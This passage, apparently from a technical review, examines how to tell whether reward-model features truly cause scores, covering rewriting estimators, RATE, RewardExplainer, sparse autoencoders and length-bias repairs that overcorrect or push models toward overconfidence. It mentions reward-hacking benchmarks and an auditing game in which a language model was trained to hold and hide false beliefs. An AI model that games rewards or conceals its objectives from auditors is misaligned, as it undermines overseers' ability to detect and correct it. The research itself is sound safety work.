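The assumption also fails when the corrections are incomplete. Suppose each rewrite fixes half of the remaining typos, so that a response with eight has four after the first rewrite and two after the second. If each typo lowers the reward by 0.1 points and the original response had the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.4 points too low and the RATE estimate is 0.2 points too high.

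The other assumption is additivity, which means that a side effect changes the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute. Suppose GPT-4o adds headings to everything it rewrites, and the reward model gives one point for headings in a long response but none in a short one. If the original responses, which the analyst wants to explain, have no headings, lengthening them would not change their scores. RATE would still report an effect of one point, because it compares long and short rewrites that both have headings.

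Some side effects of an edit are unavoidable. Adding a worked example to a response makes it longer, and removing the example makes it shorter again, so the change in length does not cancel. In this case, RATE estimates the total effect of adding an example, including any effect of the extra words. A developer may want to know that total effect, but it is not the strength of a direct arrow in a graph that also includes length.

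### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel and scored all the reviews with FsfairX, an open reward model that penalises typos. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimator compares the original with a rewrite, so it estimates the vowel's effect as −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and estimates zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, and RATE's stayed near zero.

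The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because a review's length should have little effect on whether it is classified as positive. The researchers resampled about 9,000 film reviews to vary the correlation between length and sentiment, from none, where half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long, to complete, where all of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones were long. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply as the correlation increased. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

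In a third test, on 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, the researchers varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. They did not know the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, but that effect should not depend on how they sampled the responses. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant.

These tests show that RATE handles correlations in the original data well, but they provide less evidence about side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o added the same amount of substance whenever it lengthened a response, RATE would be wrong by the same amount in every sample, so its estimate would look stable despite the error.

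### Is length bias smaller than it looks?

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

They also compared FsfairX with a model from NCSOFT designed to correct several of FsfairX's supposed biases, including a preference for long responses. By RATE's estimate, NCSOFT's model reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison suggests, presumably because FsfairX had less bias to remove. The changes may also have introduced an unintended penalty for complexity.

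Nobody knows the true effects in these models, so the gap between the estimators does not by itself show that RATE is right. If GPT-4o's longer versions contain more useful content, RATE overstates the effect of length, and the naive estimates are even further off than they seem. But GPT-4o may also fail to remove what it added. In the example about solid-state drives, the shortened answer still included an explanation that the original lacked. If the two rewrites differ little in length, RATE will find a small effect even in a model that rewards length. Analysts should therefore report the length of both rewrites, and preferably the change in score per hundred words.

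### Testing many attributes at once

RATE takes one attribute at a time. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) instead explains why a reward model prefers one response to another by editing both responses along 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words, then makes the preferred response worse in that respect or the other response better. If the edit reverses the preference, it is called a counterfactual, and the attribute counts as strongly relevant. Otherwise it is called a semifactual, and the attribute counts as weakly relevant.

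The researchers tested three small reward models on 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They found at least one counterfactual for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% of those about helpfulness and 33% of those from HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer. Two other ways of generating edits did so in at most 26% of comparisons.

The share of comparisons reversed by editing an attribute roughly measures that attribute's importance. Only one of the three models was trained on the harmlessness data, and on those data it was unusually sensitive to edits that made the preferred response more harmful. This suggests that the measure reflects a real difference between the models. The same model also behaved oddly when a user asked about betting on dog fights. It preferred a response that avoided answering, but scored that response even higher when edits made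 it disrespectful or added false information.

Whether an edit reverses a preference depends on how far apart the two scores were initially. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by one point reverses the preference when the gap is half a point but not when it is two points, although the attribute affects the reward equally in both cases. The average change in score avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues also compare each edit with an original response, as the single-rewrite estimator does, so GPT-4o's writing style can affect the results.

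### RewardExplainer

A fixed list of attributes cannot reveal a preference that nobody put on the list. RewardExplainer, the system by He and colleagues, lets a language model propose explanations freely. Given two responses, it describes behaviours that might have earned one of them the higher score, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." Another language model then makes two edits:

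- ADD puts the behaviour into the lower-scoring response, whose score should rise.
- REMOVE takes it out of the higher-scoring response, whose score should fall.

The researchers first trained the explainer on explanations written by GPT-4o. They then trained it further to prefer explanations that had passed both tests over ones that had not. For the evaluation, it gave three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. With FsfairX as the reward model and a small explainer, Qwen3-4B, the pass rates were:

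| Source of explanations | ADD | REMOVE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer after training on test results | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Training on the results of edits clearly helped with all three reward models in the study. Still, about half of the final explanations failed at least one test, and the tests are lenient because they count any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, half the explanations would pass a single test and a quarter would pass both. The true chance level may be lower, since an explanation can also fail because no suitable edit exists. The paraphrases that Yang and colleagues recommend would give a better baseline.

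He and colleagues first have a language model mark the phrases that show the behaviour, and the editor then makes its changes around those phrases. An AI judge scored the edits out of ten for being minimal and accurate. For REMOVE, this procedure scored 9.3 and a plain request to rewrite scored 8.0. For ADD, the scores were 9.6 and 9.4.

An edit can get a high rating and still change two things. In one of the paper's examples, the question is why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response was muddled, and mentioned that cattle have wings before denying that they can fly. To make it answer directly, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose by 2.7 points. But the new sentence also gave the response a clear, correct answer, which it had lacked. Removing the direct opening from the better response lowered its score by only 1.3 points, and that response still said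 that cattle cannot fly. The smaller number is probably closer to the effect of directness alone.

He and colleagues also looked for biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They took cases where the model disagreed with human raters, kept the explanations that passed both tests, and grouped them into six habits, including padding, prestigious language and unnecessary confidence ranges. They then added such habits to rejected responses and trained the model to keep preferring the better responses. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points came from targeting the biases. For the reward model FsfairX, targeting accounted for about 3 of 7.6 points.

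Similar searches have found biases that few people would have thought to test for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing and responses with hallucinated content.

### Editing features inside the network

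An analyst can edit the reward model's internal activity instead of rewriting the text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this activity as a combination of a few features drawn from thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

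score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Changing one weight changes the score by exactly zᵢ times the change, so it has no effect on responses where the feature is inactive. When the researchers multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose and the other scores hardly changed. SARM's largest version also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every model it was compared with, so this transparency did not reduce accuracy.

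The experiment establishes what the feature does to the score, but not what it represents. A feature that responds to the phrase "I can't help with that" would probably also be active on good answers to safety prompts, and would give much the same result as one that responds to safety itself. Also, most developers want to explain a reward model that doesn't have SARM's structure. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model, but tests the resulting safety features less directly, by using them to corrupt or clean preference data.

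In ordinary networks, finding a feature and showing that it matters are separate steps. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers find features by observation but use them for interventions, and that a feature more strongly associated with the output need not have a larger effect on it. Spurious attribution is therefore a problem inside the network too. The effect also depends on the edit, so switching a feature off and doubling it may lead to different conclusions.

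*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model with known features to show that a learned feature can point in exactly the right direction and still never activate when the true feature is present. The paper therefore tests the learned feature by switching it off when the true one is present, forcing it on when the true one is absent, and checking whether the matching output changes much more than the others. An analyst could run similar tests on a reward model by comparing the target feature's effect on relevant and irrelevant responses.

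Sparse autoencoders can also help write the edited texts. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use them to steer a language model toward or away from a feature as it writes. The resulting texts still differ in other ways, and simple comparisons of them gave significantly biased estimates until the researchers adjusted statistically for the other content.

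### Randomised instructions

An analyst who doesn't trust a rewriter can randomise the instructions that the original writer receives. The padding instruction discussed earlier, which a coin toss assigned, is an instrumental variable of this kind. The general formula for the effect of length on the score is

β = Cov(instruction, score) / Cov(instruction, length)

This works under three conditions. The instruction must change length, be unrelated to the hidden causes of length and score, and affect the score only through length. The analyst can check the first by measuring length, and the coin toss guarantees the second. The third, called the exclusion restriction, is much harder to meet because an instruction to a writer can change anything in the response. That condition does hold by construction in the test data for *IV-ICL* (2026), a method for estimating effects with instruments, because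 the outcomes existed before the researchers generated the instrument.

Suppose the instruction raises length by 0.5 units but lowers clarity by 0.1, and that a unit of length is worth 0.30 points and a unit of clarity 0.60. The formula gives (0.15 − 0.06) / 0.5 = 0.18 instead of 0.30. A weaker instruction that raised length by only 0.1 with the same side effect would give (0.03 − 0.06) / 0.1 = −0.30, which has the wrong sign, because a weak instrument magnifies even a small side effect.

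A second instruction can solve this if the analyst measures clarity. Say it raises length by 0.3 and clarity by 0.2, and so raises the score by 0.21, while the first raises the score by 0.09. The two unknown effects then satisfy two equations:

0.5 × length effect − 0.1 × clarity effect = 0.09

0.3 × length effect + 0.2 × clarity effect = 0.21

The solution is 0.30 for length and 0.60 for clarity. Each additional side effect requires another instruction that shifts the properties in a different proportion, and an unmeasured side effect still biases the result.

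*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes using randomly assigned response templates, which would constrain format independently of content, as an instrument for the effect of a response's quality on human preference. This seems mistaken, because a template that changes only the format would be an instrument for format. Using it as an instrument for quality would violate the exclusion restriction if people care about format at all. The proposal is more promising for developers who want to know how much their reward model rewards bullet points or headings.

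When the instruction is randomised, the difference in average score between responses written with and without it is the total effect of giving that instruction to that writer, even if exclusion fails. This difference shows whether asking for longer answers leads to higher scores, but not which property of the responses was responsible.

### Edits or graphs?

A good edit is better evidence about arrows into the score than a graph built from existing responses. It does not require causal sufficiency, and it can expose effects that cancel in the original data. It can also show how large a regression's error is. If the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.56 and well-controlled edits to the same responses give 0.10 in the same units, omitted causes probably account for most of the difference. The analyst can then use the difference to estimate how strong those causes are, as described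 earlier.

An analyst learns less from edits about the arrows between features, because those arrows describe how the original writer produces responses. Even if GPT-4o makes a response longer when it adds a worked example, the original writer may not. Giving that writer randomised instructions is the better test.

Edits also test only named properties. RewardExplainer and similar systems automate the naming, but a language model can propose only properties it can detect and describe. A graph has the same limitation, but the residual check described earlier can at least measure how much of the variation in scores the named properties leave unexplained.

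Editing a response cannot show why raters preferred a property, such as the confident wording discussed earlier. To find out, researchers would have to show people the edited responses and check whether they still prefer the confident version once they know which answer is correct.

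## Which repairs go wrong when the attribution is spurious?

In the length-and-substance example, the reward model gives 0.70 points per unit of substance and ignores length. Substance makes responses longer, so the graph has a false arrow from length to score with a coefficient of 0.56. A developer who believes the arrow might subtract the apparent effect:

repaired score = score − 0.56 × length

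After the repair, padding, which used to have no effect, lowers the score by 0.56 points per unit. One more unit of substance normally adds 0.8 units of length, so it now earns 0.70 − 0.56 × 0.8 = 0.25 points instead of 0.70. The repair would still seem to work, because the covariance between length and the repaired score is 0.56 − 0.56 = 0, so a new graph built from the same responses would have no edge between them.

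The repaired score is also worse at ranking responses, since its correlation with substance drops from 0.70 to 0.30. If the variables are normally distributed, the original score picks the more substantial of two responses 75% of the time and the repaired score 60% of the time. The repair lowers scores most for content that takes many words. If a unit of substance needs more than 0.70 / 0.56 = 1.25 units of length, as it might in a careful proof, adding it lowers the repaired score.

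Training passes the error on to the language model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that RLHF aims to produce:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the language model before training, r is the reward, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to π_ref. If the example is linear and Gaussian, training on the original score raises average substance by 0.70/β and average length by 0.56/β. Training on the repaired score leaves average length unchanged but raises substance by only 0.25/β. A developer who tracked only length would see the intended result and miss the smaller gain in substance.

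Subtracting a smaller false coefficient does less damage. If the developer had controlled for the imperfect rating of substance and subtracted 0.22 instead, a unit of substance would still earn 0.52 points.

### Penalising a harmless feature

Length corrections provide the best-documented cases of overcorrection. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two of them on FsfairX. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other, by Huang and colleagues, follows the calculation above but fits and subtracts a smooth curve of score against length instead of a line.

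The test used RM-Bench, a benchmark where the better response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both.

| Version of FsfairX | Accuracy, easy pairs | Accuracy, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Curve subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% |
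| Neurons edited | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Subtracting the curve turned a 39-point advantage on easy pairs into a 20-point disadvantage. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the correction mostly replaced a preference for elaborate responses with a preference for plain ones. On RewardBench, another benchmark, the same correction raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so a developer who used only that test would have thought the correction worked.

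The last row shows Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which finds neurons whose activity correlates with length, bold text or three other style features and fixes that activity at its median. A neuron that tracks substance could also correlate with length, so this method can make the same false attribution inside the network. It did little harm to FsfairX's performance on RM-Bench, but left its style bias almost unchanged.

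The researchers then used corrected reward models to label preference data and trained Llama 3 8B on the labels. With GRM, a smaller reward model, the fixed penalty made the trained model's responses 28% shorter. Their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47% to 40%, but their length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length, rose from 38% to 44%. The length-controlled rate is the better measure if the penalty removed only padding, but it hides part of the damage if the penalty also removed substance.

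Leaderboards that adjust for style, as Chatbot Arena's can, could have the same problem. Suppose one model's answers are one unit more substantial than another's, and therefore 0.8 units longer, and voters care only about substance. Adjusting for length with the false coefficient would shrink the better model's lead from 0.70 to 0.25.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) argue in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* that existing methods often confuse length with informativeness. They reimplemented one such method, ODIN, which trains separate outputs for quality and length and then discards the length output. A language model trained with it wrote answers half as long as before, and its win rate fell from 26% to 11%. With their own reward model, the answers were almost as short but won 33% of the time, so brevity alone can't explain ODIN's result. But the comparison is weak evidence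 about ODIN in general, because they moved it to a different base model and all their reward models scored 49% to 51% on the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%.

The true effect of length was unknown in all the reward models these studies corrected. The studies show that some corrections went too far or discarded something useful, but not that length was harmless to begin with. The same limitation applies to RATE's results for NCSOFT's corrected version of FsfairX, which may have gained a penalty for complexity.

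### Missing the real driver

If a developer tries to fix a length bias when something else is raising the score, that other cause stays in place. This does no harm if the cause is the substance of the response, but it could also be something undesirable, such as confident wording.

Lamparth and colleagues show that a length penalty can make such a problem worse. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens and raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty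 caused the change.

A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so penalising length discourages it, and reward models tend to reward the confident text that remains. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem. Substitution can also happen when the original attribution is correct, because it requires only that the penalised feature be correlated with another feature that the reward model rewards.

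Repairs that adjust for confounded ratings can also miss the real driver. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, work with a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They average over the values u of a recorded confounder:

P(y preferred | do(x, y, y′)) = Σ_u P(y preferred | x, y, y′, u) × P(u)

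For the HH-RLHF data, u is whether the rater's task concerned helpfulness or harmlessness. For the Reddit data, it is which of 18 communities the text came from. The formula gives the causal effect only if u includes every confounder, an assumption that Le and colleagues state. They report better results than with ordinary training. However, the adjustment would not correct for raters' expertise, for example, if experts and beginners used the same community. The adjustment also requires the model to predict how raters looking for helpfulness would judge answers to provocative prompts, though those raters may rarely have seen such prompts.

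### Collecting the wrong new data

Developers can also retrain a reward model on examples in which a suspect feature is not rewarded. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper on biases in preference models, takes pairs in which neither response has the feature, adds it to the rejected response, and keeps the original preference label. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the models' skew toward all five features tested, especially jargon and vagueness. When building similar data, He and colleagues check that the preferred response is still better after the edit.

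If a developer adds a feature only to losing responses, the reward model can learn to penalize that feature wrongly, even when every new label is correct. No study cited here documents this harm, so the following case is hypothetical. Suppose a false causal arrow leads the developer to blame worked examples. In 2,000 of the original pairs, only one response has them, and that response wins half the time. The developer adds 1,000 pairs in which only the rejected response has them. Responses with worked examples now win 1,000 of 3,000 comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model with no other information would give worked examples a reward of ln(1,000 / 2,000) = −0.69. The developer could avoid this by adding worked examples to preferred responses as often as to rejected ones.

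Kim and colleagues started with pairs in which the preferred response was longer and had GPT-4o-mini change the length of one response while keeping its meaning. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the reward model's choice, and 47% of 49,861 pairs met this test. They then used the reversed choices as new labels for training.

Those verdicts come from the same reward model that the repair is meant to correct, so its mistakes about the rewritten text become training data. Some reversals may also be caused by the rewording rather than the change in length. The paraphrase comparison described earlier would show whether this happens.

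### Declaring a model clean

After subtracting 0.56 times length, the developer in the example would find no correlation between length and score and might conclude that the bias was gone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this kind of repair always passes a linear check on the responses used to estimate the correction, even if the attribution was wrong.

They also retested Huang and colleagues' curve on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, which contains general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts pooled together. But within prompts, the four strongest models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, which contains mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses within prompts after the correction,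 and the correlation had grown in the four strongest. The correlations within prompts matter more because a reward model is used to compare responses to the same prompt.

Better tests on existing responses would not solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting language models that share a repaired reward model and test data. Every measurement on those data is the same for all four, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Yet training cleanly improves one model, improves another but adds a new bias, and fails for the other two. The result builds on earlier work on how the same preference data can fit many reward functions, including a 2023 study of reward misidentification by Tien and colleagues.

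The length example shows that the repair's effect depends on the starting model. If that model used 1.6 units of length per unit of substance instead of 0.8, the repaired score would give 0.70 − 0.56 × 1.6 = −0.20 points for each added unit of substance. Training would then make responses less substantial. An audit using only responses from the first language model could not reveal this.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough to rule out such failures. In five of the works, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those five the fall appeared only in the retests. Twelve others reported that the trained language model improved, but not whether other biases grew. The survey therefore mostly shows missing evidence rather than failed repairs. One retested method, from *One Bias After Another*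 (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), still improved the true reward with four of five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the repaired reward model to train a language model briefly, or to choose the best of several responses. Developers should do this with at least two starting models and measure length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Padding some responses would also help check a length repair. In the example, the padded responses' scores would fall, which would reveal the mistake immediately.

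### How often do auditors find planted biases?

Planting a bias in a model lets researchers check whether an audit finds it, but most such tests use language models rather than reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses a language model that the creators of a 2025 auditing game had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. No reward model had these biases. The method compared the language model's word predictions before and after training, and found several of the beliefs and their common theme.

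Auditors can also report biases that nobody planted. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes audits of language models with a hidden preference for owls or Fanta. In about 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, and in about 60% of those it reported nothing else, so roughly 15% of all audits produced only a false lead. The paper therefore counts how many independent sessions find the same preference. This helps with one-off errors, but the nuclear-energy finding recurred in both models, so auditors should also test a model without a planted bias.

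Giving an auditor more tools can make its results worse. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in clinical models. Access to the models' internals improved its results for race bias, but one internal tool, steering, lowered recovery of age bias by 0.21. Audits without internal access succeeded more often when the model's output stated the bias openly (a correlation of 0.79), but an ordinary reward model produces no such statements for auditors to read.

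For reward models, the closest thing to a success rate comes from He and colleagues' edit tests, described earlier. Across the three reward models, 38% to 48% of their trained system's explanations passed both tests. No one seems to have planted a bias in a reward model and counted how often causal discovery found it. Such a test would need a scorer known to ignore the feature, the baseline suggested earlier, because an algorithm that always reported a length bias would find every planted one.

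### Making the score independent of length

Some repairs train the reward model to give scores statistically independent of a named feature. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group responses by length and penalise differences between the groups' score distributions. They argue that a reward model which ignores length must give scores independent of it, but acknowledge that a model whose scores are independent of length does not necessarily ignore it.

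Wang and colleagues' argument fails in the length-and-substance example. The original reward model ignores length, but its scores have a 0.56 correlation with it. A linear score that gives weight a to substance needs a weight of −0.8a on length to remove that correlation, so enforcing independence would teach the reward model to penalise length. Wang and colleagues also try applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. This allows preferred responses to be longer on average, but substance still varies within each group.

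Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues make a similar assumption in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025). Their method, CARD, splits a text's representation into factors that depend on a measured spurious feature and factors that do not, and trains the reward model only on the second group. They prove that the second group can be recovered if the feature affects the first group strongly enough. But if the measured feature is length, substance depends on it, so CARD discards substance.

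The assumption is more reasonable for a stock phrase. In one test, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that the phrase was associated with correct answers, then weakened that association in the test data. In another, they linked positive shoe reviews to colour and negative ones to size. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the test conditions.

| Method | Planted phrase | Colour and size |
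|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly the most robust, though 60% is still a modest accuracy for a choice between two answers.

### Repairs without a list of spurious features

*BiasReducer* (2026) starts from seven named attributes, including length, formatting and confidence. A developer whose attribution is spurious would do better with a repair that does not require identifying the true cause, but such repairs need other assumptions.

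**Naming what should matter.** CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asks a language model which qualities make a good answer to each question. It then creates training pairs by making a response better or worse in one of those qualities. To discourage other preferences, it also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither answers it. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

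−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. A reward model that prefers the longer of two irrelevant answers therefore incurs a larger loss, even though nobody has specified length as a spurious feature.

CROME's pairwise preference model, built on Gemma 2 9B, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. It beat RRM by 12 points on safety questions, but did worse than RRM on hard chat questions in three of six comparisons. The ties helped, since every version with them beat the version without.

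CROME relies on the language model to name the right qualities. If the language model omits a quality, the new pairs do not teach the reward model to value it. The reward model might also learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. On reworded responses, CROME beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change, which suggests that what the reward model learns applies at least partly beyond the training pairs.

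**Separating factors inside the network.** *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the network's representation into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. A second output tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the prediction. The method is called CausalRM, but so is another 2026 method, so results reported under that name may refer to either.

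In one test, the researchers planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. When the phrase no longer indicated the better response, CausalRM's accuracy on test data from the same source was 1.7 points lower than when trained on clean data, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. Language models trained on mathematics with CausalRM gave correct answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary reward model.

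These results are stronger than the theory behind them. The training objective does not specify which predictors are causal. Because the planted phrase helps predict preferences, the objective should push it out of the non-causal part and could favor keeping it in the causal part. The method may resist the phrase anyway because of a separate penalty on how much information the causal part retains. If so, it works only when that penalty outweighs the benefit of keeping a spurious feature, which might not be the case for a feature that predicts preferences very well.

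**Comparing raters.** Ng and colleagues also prove that when nobody has measured the spurious feature, the factors shared by all raters can be recovered if different raters respond to different factors. These shared factors are the genuine ones only if every rater cares about every genuine factor and no spurious factor influences all the raters. If all raters liked confident or longer answers, the second condition would fail. The theorem also assumes that each rater's reward is linear in the factors, and the paper's experiments test only the version with a measured spurious feature.

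### When a false attribution does little harm

A spurious attribution does little harm when an analyst uses it only to decide what to test first. If the graph wrongly shows length as the top cause, the analyst pads some responses, finds that the scores do not change, and moves on to the next feature. Leaving out a real cause is the worse error here, because nobody will test it. The analyst should therefore use a lenient threshold for including features and add any that might be missing because their effects cancel.

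A false attribution may also do little harm if the repair barely changes the language model's training. Lamparth and colleagues call this a silent non-op and expect it when the language model was hardly exploiting the feature.

A false arrow also matters little for predicting the scores of similar responses. In the example, the regression on length predicts scores correctly on average, even though length has no effect on them. The predictions stay useful as long as length and substance are related in the usual way, but they would be too high for padded responses.
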